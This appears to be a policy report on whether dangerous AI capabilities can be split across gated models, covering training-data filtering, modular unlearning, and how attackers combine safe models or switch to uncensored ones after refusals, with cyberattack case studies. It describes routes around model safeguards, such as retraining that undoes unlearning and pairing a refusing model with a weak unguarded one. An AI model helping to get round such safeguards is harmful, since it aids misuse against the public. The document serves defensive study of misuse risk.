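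The stories illustrate what removing a topic looks like in practice. In one opening, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The baseline continued with a spaceship and a green alien. GRAM with the alien module off wrote a fluent continuation with no aliens, only tiny silver robots working in the fields.

A further experiment on the stories measured how much separation reduces general skill. When batches on sensitive topics never updated the core, the compute ratio was 0.69 on the removed topics and 0.90 on other stories. When they always updated it, the ratio on other stories rose to 0.97, but the ratio on removed topics rose to 0.89, and retraining raised it to 0.97. Training the core on the sensitive topics therefore improved its performance on other stories but also on the topics it was meant to lack. This is a small-scale example of entanglement, found even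 in children's stories about aliens and deadlines.

### Four specialist subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and more realistic data. The core data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and general research papers. The four separate subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that represented a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

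GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. Filtering needed five times as much computation because it required a separate training run for each of the five combinations of subjects tested. Retraining again reversed most of the unlearning.

A form of branching that takes less compute, which freezes the filtered base model and trains a small add-on for each subject, did about as well as GRAM in this test. But when the researchers switched on several subjects together, the add-ons generally interfered with one another, while GRAM's modules kept their performance. That would matter for a user approved for more than one sensitive field.

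These results depend on knowing which documents belong to which subject, and developers seldom have complete labels for their training text. Roland and colleagues therefore repeated the test with labels on only half of the data, using models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated every unlabelled document as general text, so the model was trained on the sensitive ones too. Filtering and the add-on method both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, though its general performance was slightly lower (0.96, against 0.99 for filtering).

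GRAM runs and updates every part of the network on an unlabelled batch. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, updates from unlabelled virology papers tend to collect there as well, though they have not tested this explanation directly. The ability to use unlabelled data is important for cybersecurity, where labelling would be especially difficult because a change that repairs a memory error in an ordinary program is general code but also records a vulnerability.

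The separation grew with model size across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As filtered models got bigger, they fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text and on virology, the subject they kept. GRAM followed the same trend. The researchers think this is probably because small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, while larger models also learn facts that appear only in specialist text. The trend is less certain at the two largest sizes because each had a single training run.

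Resistance to retraining also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the researchers retrained every model on the same sample of 512 sequences per subject, about half a million tokens. For the 800-million-parameter model, that was roughly 1.3 per cent of the baseline's training data on that subject, and for larger models the share was smaller. A serious attacker would use more data to retrain a larger model.

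The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence about hacking than it may appear. The cybersecurity data were research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core data included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. GRAM therefore separated familiarity with a research literature from everything else the model learned. The experiment did not measure whether the model could find or exploit a flaw, and a model of this size could hardly have done either.

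Roland and colleagues acknowledge most of the remaining limits. Heavily entangled abilities may be impossible for any method to separate cleanly. Loss predicts performance on real tasks well but may not capture all of it. They did not put the models through instruction tuning or other later training, which could strengthen or erode the separation. They also have no results at frontier scale, and they expect that building GRAM into a commercial training process would take considerable work.

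### Filtering biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, tested filtering against a much more determined attempt at retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on all of the data. For the others, they removed biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons.

Their filter worked in two stages to save computation. A program first searched each document for words on a list of technical terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to keep. The whole filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training required. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two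 or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents.

It was difficult to measure what the filtered models didn't know, because the standard test, a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio, is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, while random guessing would give 25. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

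The filtered models were then trained on the missing subject, with two passes over roughly 150 million tokens of scientific text, nearly 300 times the sample in the GRAM experiments. The filtering remained effective for all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. This is the strongest published evidence that a developer can keep a body of knowledge out of a model without making the model worse at other things.

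In absolute terms, the protection is modest. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more. They think good data would be harder to get. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Data would be easier to get in cybersecurity, where researchers routinely publish vulnerability reports and working exploits for others to learn from.

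The result is also limited because the models were weak even for their size and had no training as chatbots or agents. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, and making a biological weapon would take much more. O'Brien and colleagues add that such tests set only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

### When the missing knowledge comes from outside

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model can use a fact it lacks once someone supplies it. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, much as the unfiltered model did.

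A person with a filtered general model doesn't need to change its weights if a search engine, a textbook or a second model can supply the knowledge it lacks. Filtering removes stored knowledge but leaves the ability to read and reason, which is what makes a general model useful. Filtering therefore gives only limited support to the second premise of the case for splitting, that nobody can rebuild the withheld capability by combining models.

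The finding may also look worse than it is, because each answer was in the abstract and the model only had to locate it. Carrying out a long technical task with knowledge from an outside source is harder, and the experiment does not show how well a filtered model would do it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, the person could have searched for it without the model, so the model adds little. The concern is greater when the outside source is a specialist model that produces new material on request.

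Circuit breaking did better on this test. Models trained with it resisted answering even when given the abstract, and combining it with filtering was generally the strongest defence. No defence worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text. A developer that combined the two methods would rely on circuit breaking to cover what filtering can't, but retraining removes circuit breaking.

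The same finding suggests another way to split capabilities for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the company could filter sensitive knowledge out of the general model, store it in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when a trusted user is asking. The company would then need to train one model and secure the database. This would suit an ability that consists mainly of facts someone can look up.

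### Moonshot's filtered coding model

In October 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company whose Kimi models are among the leading open-weight ones, used filtering to reduce cyber skill in a far larger model. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced the cuts while introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company increased its later training. Moonshot traced the improvement partly to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage that follows the main pre-training. The other source was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed security data from both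 stages and kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version with the security data left in, to measure the difference.

In the internal test, the model had to write exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores of 90.5 per cent for the version without the cuts, 81 per cent for the released model and 33.3 per cent for K3.

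Without Moonshot's cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3 (90.5 − 33.3). The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain (9.5 ÷ 57.2 = 0.17).

The scoring may slightly understate the effect, because allowing three attempts can hide a loss of reliability. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the model's success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54 to 43 per cent. That drop is noticeable, but it would not stop an attacker who can try again.

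One possible explanation for the small effect is entanglement, meaning that the general coding tasks Moonshot kept were enough to teach most of what exploit writing requires. Casper and colleagues pose a related open question: whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved.

An incomplete filter would produce a similar result. In the half-labelled GRAM experiment, filtering left a compute ratio of 0.85 on subjects it was supposed to remove, because it had missed half of the documents. Moonshot's figures do not show how much security material remained in the code and technical text it kept. Its filter could have missed a lot, because security fixes and discussions of them are scattered throughout ordinary software projects.

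The timing of the cuts also matters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it started from weights that had already been through pre-training. The cuts apparently came too late to affect what K3 had learned in pre-training, and later training could have drawn out that knowledge, as fine-tuning does with a hidden ability. *Deep Ignorance* used a sturdier method, filtering the data from the beginning. Moonshot's result is evidence about the cheaper method of making cuts after pre-training, which a developer can apply to a model it already has, and is not a fair test of filtering from the beginning.

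The released model retained a great deal of skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three new cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model did about as well as the one Anthropic had gated in June, although neither completed the hardest range. This is a useful outside check because only Moonshot can run the test behind its own figures.

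Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid extending the frontier of cyber ability with a freely downloadable model, which is a narrower aim than removing the skill. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A cut of 9.5 points may be enough to keep a model slightly behind its rivals, but it is far from producing a general model without the offensive skill.

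### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can remove precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, because that knowledge comes from a small share of the documents. Filtering has done little to suppress tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with a harmful request, and they suggest this is because tendencies don't require precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues also describe mixed results. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to have a lasting effect, but filtering out a niche topic does not, and one study found that a version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two abilities are so intertwined.

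Exploit writing fits neither category well. It depends partly on facts, such as how a particular browser defence works and how earlier attackers got around it. Filtering could plausibly remove those facts, and their removal may explain some of the 9.5 points that Kimi lost. But most of the work is following what a program does and noticing where it departs from what its developers intended, and repairing code requires the same skill.

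Cybersecurity also differs from biology in how a model gets information about the target. Nobody can deduce from general reading which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment. Someone has to run the experiment, and a model has to read the result. A software flaw, however, is in the program's code, which a person asking a model to find the flaw usually supplies. Much of cybersecurity therefore resembles the test in which O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the relevant abstract, where filtering offered little protection.

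Anthropic also attributes Claude Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvement. Such statements are limited evidence, because a model without dedicated cyber training may still have been trained on a lot of security material. For example, Maier says that nobody deliberately trained Kimi to hack, but Moonshot had found security tasks in Kimi's reinforcement learning.

Kimi K3 is the best counterexample to the idea that coding ability always brings hacking ability with it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploit tests. A possible explanation, according to the article, is that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so it would have seen few examples of such work. If this is right, K3's training data was in effect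 filtered, and the filtering limited its offensive skill. But this explanation is a hypothesis that rests on a disputed accusation about how Moonshot trained K3.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar gap in exploit writing, so offensive skill can lag behind general skill for a time. But the lag shrank within months in both companies' later models, despite Moonshot's cuts.

For cybersecurity, the first premise holds only partly. A developer can probably filter out specialised facts and slow the growth of offensive skill, but no published experiment has produced a strong coding model that is poor at hacking and stays that way through further general training. The experiment that would come closest to settling this is to train a large coding model with security data filtered out from the start of pre-training, then seriously try to retrain it.

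Such an experiment would also need to measure how much the filtering reduces general coding ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so it is clearly still a capable coding model after Moonshot's cuts. Without a matching score for the unfiltered version, though, we can't tell whether the cuts made it worse at coding. If the cuts achieved so little mainly because offensive skill is entangled with general coding skill, a deeper cut would have to remove some of the general coding data, and coding is the first ability Moonshot advertises.

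## What several models can do together that none does alone

The second premise of the case for splitting is that nobody can combine models to rebuild the withheld capabilities. Researchers showed in 2024 that two models together can produce harmful results that each refuses or fails to produce alone. Rebuilding a skill that only a gated model has is harder, and whether it works depends on which part of a task needs that skill.

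### Safe models and safe sets

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the problem a formal setting:

- M is the set of models that a user can reach. Each model m in M turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x).
- At turn n, the user looks back at every model, prompt and output so far, then chooses a model mₙ and a prompt xₙ.
- A test r gives r(o) = 1 if an output is the harmful result the user wants, and r(o) = 0 if it isn't.
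- The user succeeds if some output passes the test within N turns, and otherwise fails.

If M contains one model, this is the usual test for misuse. Here, a model is safe if no series of N prompts to it alone produces the harmful result, and a set is safe if no series of N prompts spread over its members does. Every model in a safe set is safe, because the user can send every prompt to the same model. But a set of safe models may still be unsafe, because the user can also switch between them. Similarly, a bank box with two locks opens only when both keyholders use their keys.

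Switching between models helps a misuser when the models fail for different reasons. A strong model with good safeguards may be able to do a harmful task but refuse, while a weak model without safeguards may comply but fail. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with harmful work that is fairly easy, so two such models may be able to cover the whole task even when the strong model's safeguards work as intended. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a model that always declines harmful requests can enable misuse.

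The definition also needs a limit on the user's own ability. Someone who can already write the harmful output could have a model copy it, so every set of models would count as unsafe. Jones and colleagues therefore consider only users who can't produce the result themselves, either because the process has to run automatically or because the task is beyond human ability. Their analysis doesn't cover an expert who does the hardest part by hand and uses models for the rest.

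### The vulnerable-code experiment

To test the idea, Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write programs that did a stated job but contained a particular security flaw. An attacker might slip such code into an open-source project and exploit it later. They used 300 examples, combining each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws. They paired each of three Claude 3 models, which were among the strongest at the time, with each of five weaker open-weight models.

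They also ran two baselines on every model. In one, a single model attempted the whole task at once. In the other, a single model went through the same steps as the pair, which shows how much of any gain comes from dividing the work and how much from adding a second model. The success rates with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the Claude models, were:

| Weaker model | Alone, in one go | Alone, in steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
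|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone scored zero on both baselines because it nearly always refused. In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B's score rose from about 3 per cent to 43 per cent with Opus. Working in steps barely helped Llama by itself, so nearly all of the gain came from adding Opus.

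Mistral 7B with Opus scored highest, but Mistral reached 24.3 per cent alone. Anyone could download Mistral, so about half of that pair's success was available without Claude. Mixtral gained only six percentage points from Opus and did slightly worse with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model, than it did alone. Combining models can make a large difference or hardly any, and a pair's score is hard to interpret without the weaker model's score alone.

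The effect was smaller in a second experiment, on 130 tasks that called for hacking scripts, where Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8 per cent to 21.5 per cent with Opus. Results in both experiments generally improved when either model was stronger, and Jones and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models advanced.

The evidence has clear weaknesses. Claude 3 Opus helped to write the tasks, which were about as hard as exercises in an advanced programming class. GPT-4 judged the answers because paying experts to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and even some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. The researchers argue that a jump from 3 to 43 per cent is too large for judging errors to explain, which is plausible. They did not try hard to bypass Claude's safeguards directly, so the experiment doesn't show that combining models was the easiest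 way to get the result.

A more important limit for the question of splitting is that Claude contributed ordinary programming skill to the vulnerable code, which no developer proposes to gate. The two models together got around a refusal, but they did not rebuild a skill that both lacked.

### When a withheld skill is a bottleneck

An example with invented numbers shows why this difference is important. Suppose a harmful task has three stages, all of which must succeed. A general model succeeds at the first two stages 90 per cent of the time but always refuses the third. A weak model without safeguards attempts everything, with success rates of 30, 20 and 80 per cent. The chance of completing the task is the product of the three rates:

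| Who does the work | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak model alone | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.048 |
| The better model at each stage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| The same, but with a harder stage 2 that needs a withheld skill | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.036 |

Together the models succeed about 13 times as often as the weak model does alone. The general model's refusal at stage 3 barely lowers their combined success rate, because the weak model does that stage well.

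The last row changes the task so that stage 2 needs a more advanced skill, which the developer has moved from the general model to a gated specialist. The general model, which would still succeed at this stage 90 per cent of the time if it had the skill, now succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, as does the weak model. The whole task therefore succeeds 3.6 per cent of the time. Even if the models at the other stages never failed, that figure could not exceed 5 per cent.

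For a set of models M and a task with k stages, the general formula is:

P(M) = max p(m, 1) × max p(m, 2) × … × max p(m, k)

Here p(m, i) is the chance that model m succeeds at stage i, and each maximum is taken over the models in M. Moving a skill behind a gate multiplies the total by the best success rate at that stage among models outside the gate, divided by the rate before the split. In the example, this factor is 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or one eighteenth. If the developer had withheld the stage 1 skill instead, the weak model could still have done that stage with a 0.3 chance of success, and the total would have fallen only to 0.216, a third of its former value. A split therefore works when it withholds a bottleneck, meaning a skill that the task requires and that no available model can replace.

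The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The stages are independent, so success at one does not change the odds at the next.
- Handing work from one model to another costs nothing and loses nothing.
- The user can check the result of each stage and knows when to move on.

Real attacks break all three to some degree. An early mistake can make every later stage harder, which lowers the total. A model may also misread work that another model began. And if nobody can tell whether stage 2 succeeded until stage 3 has failed, the user wastes effort on bad results.

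Checkable results can also work against the developer, because they make it worthwhile to try again. If each attempt at stage 2 had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 45 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁵), and the total would be back to 0.648. Software flaws are unusually easy to check, since a program either crashes or doesn't. But attempts by the same model are rarely independent. A score of 5 per cent may mean that the model always solves one target in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repetition would not help. Judging a bottleneck requires knowing which of these applies, and this cannot be determined from an average success rate.

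Among the capabilities gated in 2026, exploit writing comes closest to the bottleneck case. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5 produced ten times as many complete Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 but was only slightly better at reproducing a flaw from a description. If Opus 4.8 were the best ungated model, withholding Mythos 5 would have cut the chance of writing a working exploit to a tenth and left the search for flaws almost unaffected. Any ungated model better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits would weaken the bottleneck, whether or not anyone combined it with Claude.

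### Mixed teams on security tasks

Models can also complement each other when none of them refuses, because they are good at different things. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the flaw-reproduction benchmark of that name, found little overlap between the tasks that different models solved. Their combined successes covered 27.2 per cent of the benchmark. This result shows that the models' skills differ, but not that they can work together to solve a task that each fails alone.

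*Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) reports a more direct test by XBOW, a company whose agent looks for vulnerabilities in its customers' websites. The agent had 80 steps to demonstrate a vulnerability in each task, and XBOW counted the task as solved if either of two runs succeeded. The agent solved 46.4 per cent of the tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 57.5 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, and 68.8 per cent when it switched between the two models during a task.

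A run with each model separately solved only 57.2 per cent, so the improvement came from the models building on each other's steps rather than from having two different models try the same task. Ziegler attributes this to hard tasks needing several good ideas, some of which one model produces more easily and some the other.

The mixture helped most when the models tended to fail on different tasks. Two Anthropic models together did no better than their average, and adding a much weaker model could make the result worse. So if a company splits capabilities across models, the most useful models to combine with its general model probably come from its competitors.

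Four weeks later, XBOW (2025) reported that its agent did far better with a single new model, OpenAI's GPT-5, than with the earlier mixture of Sonnet and Gemini. In a single run on live targets, the GPT-5 agent found 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the mixture had found, while the mixture found only 23 per cent of those found with GPT-5. An attacker with access to both would probably have preferred GPT-5, which makes substitution a more serious threat to a split than recombination in this case.

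By 2026 companies were selling systems built from several models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, which runs more than 100 specialised agents on a mixture of large and small models to find and confirm vulnerabilities. Using generally available models, it scored 88.45 per cent on CyberGym, about five points above the next entry on the leaderboard. GeekWire reported that MDASH had overtaken Anthropic's gated Mythos.

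A team of models that anyone could buy beat a gated model on CyberGym, a public cyber benchmark, but this does not mean the team had recreated the gated skill. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce flaws that have been described to them, the task on which gated and general models differ least. A high score is weak evidence that a team can write a complete exploit for a well-defended browser.

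It is also unclear how much of the score came from mixing models. Microsoft says that "no single model is best at every stage" and treats disagreement between models as evidence of whether a finding is real. But it did not report a score for MDASH with only one model. It also credits much of the performance to the surrounding system, so a single strong model in that system might have done nearly as well.

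MDASH also helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical, which is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark. But Microsoft was examining its own code with specialists who knew it well. An outsider with the same models would lack the private source code and much of that expertise.

In August Microsoft added a small security model of its own to MDASH. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) say in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the small model can handle up to 90 per cent of the tasks and leave the hardest to OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4, at half the cost of Microsoft's previous best combination. A similar division of work would help an attacker with only occasional access to a strong model, since most of the tasks would not need it.

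The new pair scored 96 per cent on CyberGym if any crash counted as a success, 90.4 per cent if at least one of its answers had to trigger the known flaw, and 86.3 per cent if it had to choose a single answer. The scoring rule changed the result by nearly ten points, more than the gap between MDASH and its closest rival in May. The security company TrendAI led the leaderboard that month with 97 per cent, which left little room for the benchmark to distinguish the best systems.

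The Japanese company Sakana AI went further by marketing combined models as a way around restricted access. It had already reported in *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* that three models together solved many more abstract puzzles than any did alone. In June 2026, *Sakana Fugu* announced a language model trained to delegate work to other companies' models. It did not use Fable 5 or Mythos Preview because neither was publicly accessible. Sakana nevertheless advertised its strongest version as matching both on engineering, scientific and reasoning benchmarks, without the risk that export controls would cut customers off.

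These comparisons use scores that the other developers reported for their own models, so the test conditions may differ. The same caution applies to the later security version, Fugu-Cyber. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a score of 86.9 per cent on CyberGym and calls this comparable to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, two gated models. Sakana gates its combination of models too, reviewing every application for access by hand. This restricts access only to Fugu-Cyber, and outsiders can still connect publicly available models with their own agent framework.

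These results make the second premise doubtful for finding and reproducing flaws, where groups of available models have matched gated ones. They are much weaker evidence about exploit writing, the skill that the 2026 gates mainly protected.

### Who keeps track of a long attack

The three-stage example treats an attack as a series of separate jobs. The steps of a long break-in are harder to separate, because what the intruder learns on one machine determines what to try on the next. Someone who doubts the danger of recombination can therefore argue that one model has to hold the whole context, and that a well-guarded model should then refuse, while a weak one will lose track of the attack.

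Several models can work together partly because an agent framework can hold the context for them. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the software includes it in the new input. In XBOW's experiment, both models worked from one running record of the task, and each received the other's steps as if they were its own. Switching models halfway through did not disrupt the work, and it improved the results.

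The objection still has some force when safeguards are involved. A guarded model that receives the full record also receives evidence of the work's purpose, and its safeguards can act on that. If the record stays with an unguarded model, that model has to do the planning, which is where agents often fail. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, 2026), a panel diagnosed the main weakness of agents using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 in multi-stage security exercises, and most often named planning and strategy. But in one scenario where the agents divided up the work themselves, the panel mostly blamed the execution of individual actions.

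Results from outside security also suggest that the division of roles matters. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tested pairs in which one model planned and another carried out the plan. Mixed pairs scored best on all five benchmarks, though some leads were tiny. On a set of mathematics problems, the best mixed pair scored 80.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles scored 80.2 per cent at about five times the cost. In another test, DeepSeek-v4-pro planning for Hunyuan-3-preview scored 65.8 per cent, and the pair scored 31.1 per cent with the roles reversed. But on a medical benchmark, Opus carried out tasks well whichever model planned, so there is no general rule about which role needs the stronger model.

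*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small open-weight model, with help from stronger, guarded models, solved between 33 and 78 per cent of selected security tasks it had failed alone. Some other small models gained little or nothing from such help.

Recombining capabilities is harder because one model has to keep track of the attack, but this obstacle shrinks as open-weight models get better at planning.

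### Testing combinations

Developers usually report dangerous capabilities as scores for individual models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, compare individual models on ExploitBench. Such tests are necessary, but they would miss the risk in the three-stage example. Tested separately, the general model would score 0 and the weak model 0.048, but together they reach 0.648. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) similarly concludes from tests of 18 models that a system's safety largely follows that of its weakest member.

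*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly where a system's capabilities depend on its tools and on other systems it interacts with. A developer's own tests cover the model it is about to release, but the danger may come from combining that model with another company's product.

A useful test of model combinations depends on the choice of tasks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) requires tasks that weak models fail, guarded strong models refuse, and strong models without safeguards can complete. Otherwise, a pair could succeed because the weak model can already do the task alone, or fail because no available model can do any part of it, and neither result would show whether combining models gets around the safeguards.

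To test a split, the developer also has to run its gated specialist on the same tasks and compare its score with what the general models achieve together. The difference measures how much capability the gate still withholds from someone who can combine models.

The test should also include the baselines that Jones and colleagues used, with each model working alone, both in one go and in steps. Every condition should use the same agent framework and number of attempts. Otherwise, gains from a better framework or a few extra attempts could be mistaken for a benefit of combining models, as may be the case with MDASH.

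The number of combinations is a practical problem. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) studied add-ons that give agents new abilities. One add-on might read private files and another might send data over the internet. Each passes a safety check alone, but an agent with both could leak the files. An automated scan of 211,575 pairs of individually safe add-ons flagged 22 per cent of them. People checked a sample of the warnings and found about 18 per cent valid, which suggests that roughly 4 per cent of all pairs are unsafe.

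Just 651 add-ons form about 212,000 pairs and about 46 million groups of three. The scan took little compute because it compared lists of permissions, but testing whether two AI models can complete a long attack together requires running the attack, probably several times. A scan can't replace such trials, because the add-on study also found that behavior varied widely among nine AI models, from carrying out the whole harmful sequence to refusing almost everything.

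Testing each stage separately would reduce the work. With 20 models and five stages, there are 3.2 million ways to assign one model to each stage (20⁵), but only 100 success rates to measure (20 × 5). The developer could put the best rate for each stage into the formula above and look for a bottleneck, then run full trials on the few most promising combinations. Full trials would still be necessary because the formula doesn't account for losses when one model hands work to another. The reversed pair of DeepSeek and Hunyuan shows how much the arrangement can matter.

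No single company is well placed to test all the combinations of models that an attacker might use. A company can buy access to a competitor's general model, but it needs the competitor's approval to test a gated specialist. An outside evaluator with access to several companies' models could test more of these combinations, including those in which an approved user of one specialist takes its output to another model.

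The results would also go out of date. Jones and colleagues call for developers to keep retesting for as long as a model is in use, because each new release can be combined with the models already available. In the three-stage example, a new open-weight model that managed stage 2 half the time would raise the total from 0.036 to 0.36, even if the developer had not changed its general model or gate.

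## What attackers have done when a model refused

Jones and colleagues showed that a second model can finish a job the first one refuses, but they chose both the models and the tasks. A real attacker who meets a refusal can also argue with the model, do the work by hand, take the whole job to a more permissive model, or give up. The many accounts of AI-assisted break-ins that investigators published in 2026 are fairly clear about which models attackers used, but much less clear about why.

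Three patterns matter when capabilities are split across models. An attacker may switch entirely to another model, which is substitution. An attacker may divide the work among several models, which is recombination if it gets around a refusal or fills a gap in skill. Or an attacker may combine general models with a gated specialist, using the specialist only for the step that needs it.

### The operator who relied on DeepSeek

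In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who had set up several AI coding tools on one machine, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. But for autonomous attacks, the operator relied on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, running in an open-source framework that had no safeguards of its own.

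The recovered record of the autonomous work is a single session from 7 May in which the only human input is the initial task. DeepSeek picked a software product with a known flaw, found 84 installations and identified one as vulnerable, but that system lacked a setting the exploit needed. The model then chose a more widely used product, sampled about 100 of 25,209 installations in China, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It got into none of them because the exploit needed a page that was open without a login.

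Unit 42's figure of more than 460 targets covers both this autonomous work and attacks the operator ran by hand. None of the autonomous attacks fully compromised its target. The operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Those 14 confirmed successes are about 3 per cent of 460. The true number of successes may be higher, because Unit 42 also lists attempts on another 12 systems without confirming a result, and the operator had deleted a file of further targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary from a university security centre, counts only the three data thefts.

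In Unit 42's view, the attacks failed by a narrow margin, and systems with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable to them, so the failures don't show that DeepSeek's model was too weak for the job. But because the model was using exploits that other people had already published, the case doesn't show whether it could have written its own, which is the skill the 2026 gates mainly restrict.

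The claim that refusals drove the operator to DeepSeek rests partly on inference. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after continued attempts it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls "likely" made Western models less effective for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led the operator to choose the most permissive model. It cites no message in which the operator gives that reason.

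There is even less evidence about Claude. The recovered Claude Code history has ten entries, which cover connection tests, checks of the model setting and one software installation. None is a refused attack. The operator also had other reasons to prefer DeepSeek. It was available directly, while Claude Code and Codex went through a third-party relay, and another of the operator's tools already used DeepSeek to sort news about new vulnerabilities. Unit 42 interprets the light use of the other tools as the operator comparing available products.

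Codex may also have contributed more than the summaries suggest. UT Austin RSOC states that the operator used neither Western tool for attacks, but Unit 42 says only that it can't verify how the operator used Codex, because no chat logs survived. The operator had given Codex full access to exploit-development folders, and Unit 42 calls their overlap with the successful campaigns notable. If Codex helped prepare attacks that the operator then ran by hand, the operator divided the work between models rather than simply abandoning one for another.

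### Refusals that sent someone elsewhere

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, recorded a much clearer switch between models in an August study of AI conversations and files that attackers had left exposed. One attacker, a Spanish speaker, was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, aiming to steal cryptocurrency. The model resisted, and after a long attempt to persuade it, the attacker moved to an uncensored model, one without the usual refusals, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's agent copied an app's database, with records of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

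In this case we know the order of events, and the refusal clearly prompted the switch. The attacker seems to have lost little by switching, since the apps had elementary security faults that didn't require an especially strong model.

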